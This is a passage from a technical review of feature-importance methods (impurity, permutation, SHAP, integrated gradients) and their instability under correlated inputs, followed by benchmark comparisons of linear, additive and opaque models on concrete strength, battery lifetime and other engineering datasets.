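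This happens because an input with more possible splits is more likely to have one that looks good by chance, just as running more hypothesis tests makes a chance finding more likely. A two-category input offers one possible split, an input with four unordered categories offers seven, and a continuous input offers one between each pair of neighbouring values.

*Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) proved that more data does not remove the bias. In its main example, the outcome is X + Z + noise, where X is continuous, Z takes two values and all three terms have variance 1. X and Z matter equally, yet in fully grown trees their shares of the importance converge to 2/3 and 1/3. Once a tree has split on Z, Z is constant within each branch, so further splits there can only use X. The algorithm can keep splitting on X until it has fitted the noise too, and this fit to the noise counts towards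 X's importance.

Their remedy is to add a tiny random number to each categorical input, which gives the input as many possible splits as a continuous one. Both shares then converge to 1/2. Prediction errors on 51 datasets barely changed. In one simulation with 25 continuous and 25 two-valued inputs, the chance that a random forest ranked a relevant input above an irrelevant one rose from 80% to 94%. The rankings from XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, hardly changed. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents another correction, which is almost as fast to compute as the standard measure.

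Many design choices have only two values, such as coated or uncoated. Polishing was one of these in the waveguide study, so this bias may have lowered the forest's 1.4% importance for it, if that figure was based on impurity.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a fitted model's accuracy depends on an input. The analyst scores the model on some data, shuffles that input's values among the rows, scores the model again and records the drop in score. The importance is the average drop over repeated shuffles. As scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* points out, this works for any model and on data not used for training, so an input that only helped the model fit noise need not appear important.

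For a correct linear model, shuffling input j raises the mean squared error by 2b²s², where b is the input's coefficient and s is its standard deviation. The factor of 2 arises because the original and shuffled values each have variance s², so their difference has variance 2s². In the steel example from the previous section, the increase is 800 MPa² for tempering temperature and 128 MPa² for carbon. Both figures are positive, although a higher tempering temperature lowers the strength and more carbon raises it, and neither figure gives the change in strength per unit of input.

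Importance values also depend on the metric used to score the model. In scikit-learn's example, a regression on data from diabetes patients, the importance of the patient's sex is more than two standard deviations above zero when the metric is R² but not when it is percentage error.

Strobl and colleagues found that permutation importance does not, on average, favour inputs with many possible values, but its scores for those inputs vary more. With a moderately weak signal, a standard random forest ranked the one informative input first in only 40% to 50% of runs. A forest that chose its splits by significance tests and grew each tree on a subsample drawn without replacement ranked it first in 73% of runs.

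### SHAP values

As the previous section described, SHAP averages the change that an input brings to one prediction over every order of adding the inputs. To write this as a formula, call any subset of the inputs a coalition, and let v(S) be the model's average prediction when only the inputs in coalition S are known. With d inputs, the SHAP value of input j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

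where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when j joins the coalition. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before j.

Suppose a model predicts a bearing's temperature. The average prediction is 50 °C. It is 60 °C if only the high load is known, 55 °C if only the high speed is known, and 80 °C with both. Load raises the prediction by 10 °C when it is added first and 25 °C when it is added second, so its SHAP value is the mean of the two, 17.5 °C. Speed raises it by 5 °C or 20 °C, so its value is 12.5 °C. The two SHAP values add up to the 30 °C difference between this prediction and the average.

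A model needs a value for every input, so SHAP has to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown. Marginal SHAP takes values from a set of background rows and averages the predictions, while conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the inputs are independent. The choice of background rows also affects the result, because SHAP measures each case against the average prediction for those rows.

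Calculating an exact Shapley value for one of 20 inputs would require comparing more than 500,000 pairs of coalitions. General-purpose software therefore estimates the value from a sample of coalitions, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees to calculate exact values quickly. TreeSHAP has more than one version. Filom notes in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that marginal values depend only on the function the model computes, unlike values from the popular tree-specific version.

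Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that a SHAP value combines an input's effect with the input's distance from its mean. It is therefore not an effect per unit of input, although it has a sign and is in the outcome's units. A steel bar tempered at the average temperature has a SHAP value of zero for temperature, however sensitive its strength is to heat. A bar tempered 30 °C above the average has a SHAP value of −15 MPa, and dividing this by 30 recovers the coefficient of −0.5 MPa per degree.

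That division is exact only for a linear model with independent inputs. In simulations, Ragodos and colleagues found that a linear true relationship brought SHAP closer to the true effects but did not make it reliable. They also reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. In 42% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model.

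Analysts usually rank inputs over a whole dataset by averaging their absolute SHAP values, which discards the sign. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) cites evidence that in tree models these averages, like impurity importance, can favour inputs with many distinct values.

### Gradients in neural networks

A network's output is a smooth or nearly smooth function of its inputs, so software can compute the output's slope with respect to each input. This slope, the gradient ∂f/∂x_j, has the same units as a regression coefficient once the analyst has undone any standardisation of the inputs. Trees have no useful gradient because their predictions change in steps.

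A gradient measures how a network's prediction responds to a small change in an input at one point. Suppose a network predicts that each litre per minute of coolant lowers a motor's temperature by 10 °C, up to 4 litres per minute, and that more coolant has no further effect. At 6 litres per minute the gradient is zero, although the network predicts that the motor would be 40 °C hotter without coolant.

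Integrated gradients address this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a reference case x′ to the actual case x:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With no flow as the reference, coolant's contribution is −40 °C. The contributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the actual input and the reference, but they depend on the reference chosen. The zero gradient is the right figure for an engineer considering a bigger pump, while −40 °C is right for someone asking whether the motor needs cooling at all.

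| Method | What it measures | Direction | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity reduction | Training variance removed by splits on the input | No | Share of the total |
| Permutation | Rise in error after shuffling the input | No | Units of the error measure |
| SHAP | Share of one prediction's distance from the average | For one case | Outcome units |
| Gradient | Slope of the prediction at one point | At one point | Outcome units per input unit |
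| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from a reference case | For one case | Outcome units |

Given these differences, it is not surprising that the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.)

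### Two copies of one input

Suppose a data logger stores the same temperature, standardised to variance 1, in two columns, and the outcome equals that temperature. Model A predicts with the first column alone, while Model B averages the two. Both models predict every row perfectly.

Shuffling the first column raises A's mean squared error by 2.0, and shuffling the second leaves it unchanged, so their permutation importances are 2.0 and 0. In B each column has a weight of one half, so each has a permutation importance of 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. Someone who saw only A's figures might disconnect the second sensor as useless, and someone who saw only B's might greatly underestimate how much temperature matters.

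There are infinitely many such models, because any prediction of the form w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ is perfect. The importances are 2w² and 2(1 − w)², so if w is 3, they are 18 and 8. Statisticians call the set of models that fit the data about equally well the Rashomon set. Each importance is correct for its own model, but none of them is a property of the temperature itself.

The example also shows that shuffling can create impossible rows. The two columns always match in reality, and A and B agree on matching rows. Their importances differ only because shuffling creates rows where the columns don't match. Real data has a similar but milder problem. If the operators of a moulding machine raise temperature and pressure together, shuffling temperature creates cold runs at high pressure, where the model has to extrapolate. Marginal SHAP also creates such combinations when it fills in missing inputs.

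In random forests, correlation between inputs can lower or raise their permutation importance. Two inputs that carry the same information can both look weak, because the forest can still use one when the other is shuffled. In a scikit-learn example, every input to a forest trained on tumour measurements seems unimportant. An input with little effect of its own can also gain importance from being correlated with an influential one. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, traced this to the trees' tendency to split on correlated inputs and to the shuffle, which breaks an input's link to the other inputs as well as to the outcome. Whether the added importance is a bias depends on the purpose, according to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. It can help a geneticist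 looking for the region of a relevant gene, but a designer choosing between two settings needs their separate effects.

### A ranking that suits every good model

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, no importance ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one input above another whenever the model's importance figures do. A stable ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce, and a complete one orders every pair of inputs without ties.

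The proof assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, such as temperature and pressure, one good model gives more importance to temperature and another gives more to pressure. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say temperature. If the ranking is also stable, it must put temperature first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that gives more importance to pressure.

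The theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often good models rank inputs differently. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, 71 of which contained at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset, changing only the random seed. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair had its less common importance order in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 35% of the datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and in 93% of those with 20 or more.

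These percentages make the instability look worse than it is. A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of inputs is unstable, and a dataset with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so part of the rise from 35% to 93% comes from having more pairs. A swap near the bottom of the ranking would also matter little to a designer.

A ranking is unstable only when inputs are both correlated and similar in importance. Among the tumour measurements, two indicators of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. In a set of loan records, three correlated pairs never swapped, because one input in each pair was clearly more important.

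### Why boosted models vary from fit to fit

Boosting can turn an arbitrary early choice into a large difference in importance. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the mechanism. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, tiny numerical differences determine which one the first tree uses. That tree removes part of the shared signal, and later trees fit only the remaining errors, in which the chosen input keeps a slight advantage that accumulates over thousands of trees.

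Their theory predicts that the first input will get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the competing input, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the ratio in their experiments was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly but is unreliable for its size.

Caraker and colleagues then tested how well SHAP rankings agreed across repeated runs. They simulated 5,000 rows with 50 inputs in ten correlated groups and a linear outcome, and repeated each condition 50 times. When the correlation within groups was 0.9, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.958 for the best of 30 tuned models, 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees, and 0.977 when they averaged the SHAP values of independently trained models.

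Those differences are small, and the very large model was already the least stable when the inputs were independent, so first-mover bias can't be the whole explanation. The effect was much bigger on real data. For 21,263 superconducting materials described by 81 inputs, averaging raised agreement from 0.840 for a tuned model to 0.964, with almost the same prediction error. For the tumour data, where 21 pairs of inputs have correlations above 0.9, agreement rose from 0.376 to 0.925. The data stayed fixed in both cases, so new measurements would probably have changed the rankings further.

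Random forests avoid this mechanism because each tree is grown separately. A forest reached 0.922 on the tumour data and 0.998 on California house prices. On the house prices, the forest gave the most stable importance, but its prediction error was about 13% higher than the tuned boosted model's.

### Comparing explanations with a known answer

Importance rankings can agree between runs and still be wrong. *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), by Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino, reports a simulation in which the true ranking was known. They generated 50,000 rows with 50 inputs and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network to these data, and explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They repeated this 500 times.

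The explanations recovered the order of the top ten inputs almost perfectly when the inputs were independent. When inputs were correlated, the median rank correlation between the explanations' ranking and the true ranking typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and it was negative in some runs. The median size of the correlations between inputs was only about 0.20, although some pairs were more strongly correlated. Inputs with little or no effect were often ranked near the top.

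Cickovic and Serafino compared only two conditions, so their result doesn't show how quickly agreement falls as correlation rises. The first-mover experiments varied the correlation, but they measured agreement between runs. For a tuned boosted model on a nonlinear outcome, this agreement fell from 0.931 with independent inputs to 0.850 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.801 at 0.95.

The linear regression's coefficients should have done well in the Bank's simulation, because the true relationship was linear and 50,000 rows are enough to estimate 50 coefficients precisely unless some inputs are nearly duplicates. An engineer who fits a regression to such data has little reason to use a post-hoc ranking instead of the coefficients.

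### Random seeds and encodings

A SHAP explanation can change even when the model doesn't. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the random seeds for training and explanation separately, using six types of model and three datasets. On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, most of the variation in explanations came from retraining. On the large one, with 45,960 rows, the models were fairly stable, and most of the variation came from the random choice of 100 background rows.

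Explanations varied more for neural networks than for tree-based models. In one case, a network rejected a loan applicant with high confidence, but two explanations of that decision shared none of their top three inputs. The SHAP values often changed little, but a small change is enough to reorder inputs whose SHAP values are nearly equal. Engineering datasets are often small, so an engineer who reruns only the explanation will probably miss most of the variation.

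The way an analyst encodes an input can also change its measured importance. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income model fixed and grouped people's ages into 12 equal-width bins for the explanation. For one person, age fell from first to fifth in importance, and the size of its SHAP value fell from 0.99 to 0.37. In some cases age moved by as many as 20 places. An engineer could cause a similar shift by rounding furnace temperatures to the nearest set point. When a category such as material grade takes up several yes-or-no columns, Hwang and colleagues advise adding the columns' SHAP values to get the category's total.

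SHAP importance also depends on the case being explained. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) found that small, realistic changes to the inputs can cause large shifts in SHAP importance.

### Which of these faults affect regression?

Regression has the same fundamental problem. Models A and B are both linear regressions, and least squares has no unique solution when two columns are identical. Different equations can also fit real data equally well, as the 20-term and seven-term equations did in the waveguide study. In the impossibility paper, the extreme case is LASSO, which can drop one of two correlated inputs.

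Ordinary least squares uses no random seed, so it gives the same coefficients every time on the same data. New data can still change the ranking. In the moulding example, temperature and pressure have equal true effects, so either is equally likely to get the larger coefficient, and two independent samples would give different orders half the time.

A single regression fit is enough to show that the data can't rank the two coefficients, because it gives the standard error of their difference, which is 0.63. A forest's importance chart normally has no comparable figure, and the analyst has to refit the model many times to get one.

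Other faults affect regression less or not at all. Least squares does not search for cutpoints, so it has no built-in bias toward inputs with many distinct values. A linear model's marginal SHAP values can be computed without sampling coalitions. Encoding still affects regression, because binning an input changes what its coefficient means. When material grade is an input, each grade's coefficient depends on which grade is the baseline, but the estimated difference between any two grades does not.

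### Better ways to report importance

Several remedies give a more useful answer for correlated inputs, and the duplicate columns show how they differ.

| Method | Model A: first, second copy | Model B: first, second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 2.0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both copies shuffled together | 2.0 for the pair | 2.0 for the pair |
| Conditional permutation | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Conditional SHAP, share of credit | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
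| Accumulated local effects, slope | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Grouping is the simplest option. If the analyst shuffles the two copies, A and B, together in the same order, the rows stay realistic and both inputs get the same importance. The scikit-learn documentation suggests clustering correlated inputs and keeping one from each cluster, which simplifies the model but can lead a reader to forget the inputs left out. Cickovic and Serafino also recommend reporting groups, but warn that defining sensible ones can be a research task in itself when many inputs are correlated. Engineers often find this easier because they know which sensors measure the same thing and which settings operators change together.

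Conditional permutation, which Strobl and colleagues developed for random forests, shuffles an input only among rows with similar values of the inputs correlated with it. It measures what the input contributes beyond the other inputs, so two copies of the same temperature reading both get zero importance. That is the right result for someone deciding whether to remove one of the sensors, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether temperature has an effect.

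Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between the copies, but it requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is hard to make with many inputs and few rows. Martin and Haufe (2026) add in *cc-Shapley* that importance computed from data alone can show spurious associations even with two inputs. For example, the unloaded strain gauge from the previous section is related to the load among readings where the loaded gauge has the same value.

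Accumulated local effects show how the prediction changes with an input, without using unrealistic combinations of input values. The software divides the input's range into short intervals. For the rows in each interval, it moves the input from the lower edge to the upper edge, keeps the other inputs fixed and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these averages from one interval to the next gives a curve in the outcome's units. For a linear model, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the input's coefficient.

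An engineer can read the direction and size of an effect from such a curve, which makes it more useful for design than a permutation score. But the curve needs enough rows in each interval, and when inputs are very strongly correlated, even a small change in one input may give a combination outside the data. Each curve also describes only one model, so the curves for A and B differ.

Averaging importances over refits deals with that last problem. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues at a correlation of 0.9, averaging the importances of 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated pairs changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. They estimate that keeping the chance of a wrong order below 5% requires about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average gap between two inputs' importances and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across refits. No number of models is enough if the true gap is zero.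 For the closest pair in the tumour data, the estimate is about 120 models.

Averaging removes much of the variation due to training, but not the variation due to a limited sample. In one of the first-mover experiments by Caraker and colleagues, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in a tuned model's importances and the data sample for 38%. After averaging, the choice of model accounted for 16% and the sample for 74%. An engineer with 200 test parts should therefore refit on resampled rows as well as with new seeds.

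The remaining option is to report a partial order, in which some inputs are tied, instead of a full ranking. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models, dividing the average gap in importance between two inputs by its standard error, and treating the inputs as tied if the result is below 1.96 in absolute value. A stricter method, which ranked two inputs only if their confidence intervals did not overlap, gave an order for about 55% of the correlated pairs in their simulations. At a correlation of 0.5, only 0.2% of its rankings changed between runs. For the moulding machine, such a report might tie temperature and pressure for first place, above cooling time, until someone varies temperature and pressure separately.

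## How much more accurate are opaque models on engineering data?

The accuracy gap between regression and opaque models depends heavily on the data. On a standard dataset of concrete strengths, boosting has about half the error of a linear model. On a well-studied set of battery tests, a linear model with a single input is nearly as accurate as a deep network.

### Concrete strength: a large gap

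Yeh's table of 1,030 concrete tests gives each sample's compressive strength in MPa, along with eight inputs. Seven are the amounts of cement, water, blast furnace slag, fly ash, superplasticiser (an additive that makes wet concrete flow more easily), coarse aggregate and fine aggregate. The eighth is the concrete's age when tested.

No single column predicts strength well. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, removed duplicate and extreme rows, which left 985 tests. The best raw column had a squared correlation (r²) of 0.24 with strength, which is the R² of a straight line fitted to that column alone. They then had a program raise columns to various powers and multiply them together at random, half a million times for each split of the data. The best product was

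√cement × age^(1/4) / (√(fine aggregate) × water^(3/2)),

with an r² of 0.67. An engineer can read this ratio directly. Using 10% less water, for example, raises it by 17%.

A longer formula does somewhat better. Naser (2025), in *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models*, used symbolic regression, which searches for a compact equation, and found one with an R² of 0.75. The equation is the logarithm of a product, so it can be rewritten as a sum, in which doubling the age of an ordinary mix adds about 6.2 MPa to its predicted strength. Gradient boosting on all the inputs reached an R² of 0.95.

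These figures are not strictly comparable. The 0.67 was calculated on all 985 cleaned rows, including those used to choose the ratio, while Naser used the 1,030-row table with different splits. *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark of models for tabular data, gives a fairer comparison because it tests every model with the same procedure. The models' errors on the concrete data, in MPa, were as follows.

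| Model | RMSE, default settings | RMSE, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8.23 | 8.16 |
| Neural network | 6.37 | 5.19 |
| Random forest | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| XGBoost | 4.76 | 4.24 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 4.44 | 4.43 |
| CatBoost | 4.21 | 4.23 |

The strengths have a standard deviation of about 16.7 MPa, so the tuned linear model has an R² of roughly 0.76 and the best boosted models 0.94. This gap matters in practice because an error of 8 MPa instead of 4 could easily determine whether a mix meets its specification.

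Running ordinary least squares on the eight untransformed columns of the public data gives an R² of only about 0.6 and an error of just over 10 MPa, which is worse than the linear figure above. The difference probably comes from transforming skewed inputs such as age before the fit. Concrete gains strength quickly in its first weeks and slowly afterwards, so a straight line in age fits badly.

The explainable boosting machine's row is the most informative because the model is additive and can be read as a set of curves. It closes about 95% of the gap between the linear model and the best boosted ensemble, and the remaining 0.2 MPa is smaller than the 0.3 to 0.4 MPa spread reported for each score in the benchmark. Most of what the linear model misses here is therefore curvature and simple interactions, which an interpretable model can capture.

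### Battery life: a small gap that grew

Battery makers want to predict how long a cell will last without cycling it to failure. Attia, Severson and Witmer (2021), in *Statistical learning for accurate and interpretable battery lifetime prediction*, re-analysed tests of 124 lithium iron phosphate cells under 72 fast-charging protocols. They used data from each cell's first 100 cycles to predict how many cycles it would complete before its capacity fell below 80% of the nominal value. They trained the models on 41 cells and tested them on two other groups. The first group had 43 cells from the same batches as the training cells, with a median life of 580 cycles. The second had 40 cells from a batch cycled nearly a year later, with a median life of 965 cycles.

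The most useful input came from the discharge curve, which shows how much charge a cell has delivered by the time its voltage falls to each level. In the original analysis, Severson and colleagues subtracted the curve for cycle 10 from the curve for cycle 100 to measure how the cell had changed. They used the logarithm of the variance of this difference across voltages as the only input to a linear model. Its test errors were 138 and 196 cycles, compared with 100 and 214 for their full linear model, which could also use resistance, temperature and other measurements. A third linear model, with six inputs from the discharge data, had lower errors than the full model, at 86 and 173 cycles.

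Attia and colleagues then tried opaque models. A random forest had errors of 140 and 202 cycles, and a simple neural network had errors of 140 and 218. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, used the discharge curves from all 100 cycles and had errors of 72 and 204. Its error on the 41 training cells was only 17 cycles, so it had fit details of those cells that did not carry over to others.

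Two of the 40 later cells account for over half of the squared error in the convolutional network's second score. The network missed each of them by more than 700 cycles, but it was the most accurate of the models compared for most of the 40. RMSE gives heavy weight to large errors, even rare ones, which is appropriate for a company setting a warranty but less so for a laboratory that only wants to sort promising cells from poor ones.

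The four linear methods that used the whole difference curve gave similar patterns of coefficients. The random forest gave little importance to a feature of the curve near 3.2 V that the linear models used. However, Attia and colleagues could not fully explain the linear pattern in physical terms, so even the readable models did not fully explain why the cells failed.

These networks are now several years old, and all the cells were of one commercial type. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate battery lifetime prediction across diverse aging conditions with deep learning*, assembled data on 401 cells covering five electrode materials and 168 cycling conditions. They also introduced BatLiNet, a deep network that learns from the differences between pairs of cells as well as from each cell alone. The table gives RMSE in cycles and, for the networks, the variation across random seeds.

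| Model | Same batches | Later batch | Mixed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life of the training cells | 399 | 511 | 573 |
| Linear, log variance only | 138 | 196 | 521 |
| Linear, six discharge inputs | 86 | 173 | 1,743 |
| Linear, full | 100 | 214 | 331 |
| Random forest | 140 | 202 | 211 |
| Convolutional network | 115 ± 96 | 237 ± 107 | 261 ± 38 |
| BatLiNet | 59 ± 2 | 163 ± 12 | 158 ± 7 |

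On the later batch of uniform cells, BatLiNet's error is 10 cycles lower than the best linear model's, a difference smaller than BatLiNet's own variation between seeds. On the mixed cells, the best linear model has more than twice BatLiNet's error and more than one and a half times the random forest's. The six-input model, which was the best linear model on uniform cells, has three times the error on mixed cells that simply predicting the average life would give.

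The random forest gives better evidence than BatLiNet that flexibility helped, because BatLiNet also used charging data that most of the linear models lacked. The linear models probably failed because of an interaction in which the same change in a discharge curve means different things for different electrode materials. The comparison did not include a linear model with a separate slope for each material, so it doesn't show how much of the gap an interpretable model could have closed.

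### What determines the size of the gap

The most common reason for a large gap in accuracy is a curved relationship between inputs and output, which a linear model cannot fit well. In *Explainable Machine Learning Analysis of Temperature Effects on Mechanical Strength* (2026), a study of fibre-reinforced concrete, ridge regression had an R² of 0.58 and an error of 14.8 MPa on its training data, while gradient boosting reached 0.90 and 6.7 MPa on the test data. A model that fits even its training data badly is too inflexible to represent the physics, and more tests of the same kind would not improve it.

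Models that handle curvature well can still miss interactions between inputs. *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) includes an artificial problem in which the answer depends partly on whether two inputs match. Logistic regression had a ranking score of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing, and a support vector machine with a curved kernel scored 1.00. Tuned boosting scored only 0.72 because each of its trees had a single split. A sum of single-split trees can reproduce any curve in one input, but it can't make the effect of one input depend on another.

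Small samples reduce the advantage of flexible models, which need enough rows to distinguish a real curve from chance variation. The concrete table has 1,030 rows. The battery models had only 41, which helps explain why a neural network fit its training cells very closely but predicted new cells no better than regression did. The photonic waveguide study, with 210 devices, had a similar outcome.

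Noise in the test data narrows the measured gap between models because it adds the same scatter to every model's errors. Suppose a linear model's predictions are typically 3 MPa from the true average strength and an opaque model's are 1 MPa from it. If repeated tests of one mix scatter by 1 MPa, the measured errors are √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 MPa and √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 MPa, so the linear model's error is more than twice as large. If the tests scatter by 4 MPa, the errors are 5.0 and 4.1 MPa, so the linear model's error is only about 20% larger, even though neither model's predictions have changed.

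The size of the accuracy gap depends on the outcome being predicted, as well as on the inputs and the number of rows. In *Re-experiment Smart*, Cui, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured three properties of epoxy in 701 experiments and compared how well gradient boosting and elastic net predicted each from the same 16 inputs. Elastic net is a linear method that combines the LASSO and ridge penalties, and here it could also use squares, cubes and products of the inputs. For the temperature at which the epoxy softens, R² was 0.55 for elastic net and 0.61 for boosting. For a measure of damping, it was 0.64 for elastic net and 0.79 for boosting. For the density of links between the polymer chains, both scored 0.64.

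Cui and colleagues also repeated experiments whose measurements looked suspicious, including 14 for the softening temperature. Elastic net and boosting both had errors of 8.5 degrees with the original values in the test set, and 4.7 and 4.6 degrees with the repeated values. This reduced the measured error far more than any change of model did, but by correcting the test data rather than improving the predictions.

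Input quality matters because an engineer can build nonlinearity into the inputs and then fit a simple model, as with the concrete ratio and the battery variance. Attia and colleagues found that their one-input models had consistently larger errors when they predicted cycle life itself instead of its logarithm. Well-chosen inputs also help networks. The convolutional network's errors rose from 72 and 204 cycles to 129 and 313 when it used raw capacities instead of their differences from those of cycle 10.

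*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* supports much of this on a larger scale. Across its 137 regression datasets, linear regression and LASSO ranked in the bottom group of methods, below additive models, formula search and LASSO with polynomial terms. Linear models lost accuracy as the data became less linear, while the more flexible interpretable models performed well. All the methods performed similarly when one input correlated strongly with the outcome. Linear models also performed relatively well when there were many inputs relative to the number of rows, while additive models and single trees did worse under that condition.

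In that benchmark, a few such characteristics predicted the methods' average performance on a regression dataset, with an R² of 0.64. An engineer can therefore roughly estimate the gap in advance by checking how curved the data are and whether one input dominates. The benchmark included no ensembles or deep networks, though, so it measures the accuracy lost by using a straight line but doesn't show how much is lost by choosing a readable model.

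### Boosting and tabular foundation models

Boosting has long been the standard opaque method for tabular data, and it performed well on the concrete data, where tuned XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM had errors within 0.01 MPa of each other. It now has a serious competitor in tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many other tables.

The best-known tabular foundation model is TabPFN. Its developers trained it on a large collection of artificial tables, each generated from a random system of causes and effects. An engineer gives it the training rows and the new cases together, and it predicts the new cases' outcomes without adjusting its weights. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which tested versions 3 and 3.5, reports that this takes a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

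*TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the model's developers, lists successful uses on concrete mixes, fracture properties and other engineering data. A developer's list naturally leaves out failures, so independent tests are more useful. On the concrete strength data in *TabArena*, another foundation model, TabDPT, had an error of 4.27 MPa without tuning, about the same as the best boosted models.

*TabPFN Extensions for Interpretable Geotechnical Modelling* (2026) compared TabPFN with linear regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a Bayesian model on soil measurements from an airport site. TabPFN had the lowest error for four of five soil properties. XGBoost had the lowest for the fifth, a measure of stiffness (2,376 kN/m² against 2,692 for TabPFN). The test used a pattern of missing values in only 20 samples, so the ranking could easily change with other samples.

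Older methods can match TabPFN. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes on 29 mathematical test functions, each with 100 inputs and 1,000 training points. Gaussian processes, which are common in engineering design, predict a new case from its similarity to known ones. They had significantly lower error than TabPFN on 14 functions and significantly higher error on 12. Gaussian processes may do better on these smooth, artificial functions than they would on noisy plant data.

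Foundation models reduce the work needed to find out how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. They don't make the relationship in the data any easier to read, since the fitted network has no coefficients for temperature or water content.

### Does Rudin's claim hold?

Rudin argued that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict on structured data with meaningful features. Results on classification support this. Gosiewska and Biecek tested 30 datasets, and on the five about software defects, logistic regression scored within 0.02 of tuned boosting. On credit risk, logistic regression scored 0.79 and boosting 0.78.

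Logistic regression also scored clearly lower than boosting on some datasets, with 0.75 against 0.92 on electricity prices and 0.81 against 0.90 on speech sounds. Each boosted tree had only one split, so the boosted model was additive too. Its advantage therefore came from capturing curvature, which a readable additive model could also do. The one-split limit also means that the ties may understate what a fully flexible ensemble could do.

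Linear models tend to compare better with opaque models on classification than on numerical prediction, partly because of how analysts score classification. If failure becomes steadily more likely as load rises, a straight line and a curve rank the parts in the same order of risk and get the same ranking score. When an engineer has to predict strength in MPa, every gap between the line and the curve adds to the error.

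For regression, the answer depends on what counts as interpretable. If only linear models on the raw columns count, the claim is wrong for concrete and for mixed batteries. Muckley and colleagues likewise found that, on random splits of nine datasets, lines fitted to one engineered input had about twice the error of opaque models. If additive models also count, as they do in Rudin's argument, the concrete results support the claim. The mixed batteries remain unresolved because that comparison didn't include an interpretable model with nonlinear terms or interactions.

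### Why published gaps can mislead

Many engineering papers do not compare opaque models with linear regression. *Interpretable machine learning for predicting splitting strength of asphalt concrete* (2026) compared TabPFN, support vector regression, a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and a neural network, but no linear regression. Its results show which opaque model was most accurate, but not whether one was needed. When papers do include a linear model, it often has no logarithms or interaction terms, which makes the accuracy gap look larger than it would with a better linear model.

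Uneven tuning can create or remove an accuracy advantage. On the concrete data, tuning cut the neural network's error by 19% and XGBoost's by 11%, but changed the linear model's by less than 1%. Leaving opaque models untuned therefore understates their advantage, and Naser used default settings, as did Muckley and colleagues. Researchers who tune the method they are proposing but not the methods they compare it with overstate its advantage.

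Comparisons between readable models can also depend on how the models are set up. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that Kraus and colleagues found their own additive network could beat the explainable boosting machine, but they had set the boosting machine's number of interactions to zero. In the newer benchmark, the explainable boosting machine was often the more accurate of the two.

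A few rows of data can determine which model looks more accurate. *A Data-Driven Multi-Objective Approach for Predicting Mechanical Performance, Flowability, and Porosity* (2025) tested 21 models of ultra-high-performance concrete at default settings. Linear regression had an R² of 0.87 in training but −0.71 in testing, which is worse than predicting the average. Its largest error was 323 MPa, and those of ridge regression and LASSO were within 1 MPa of that. The likely cause is one test sample that was either very unusual or wrongly recorded.

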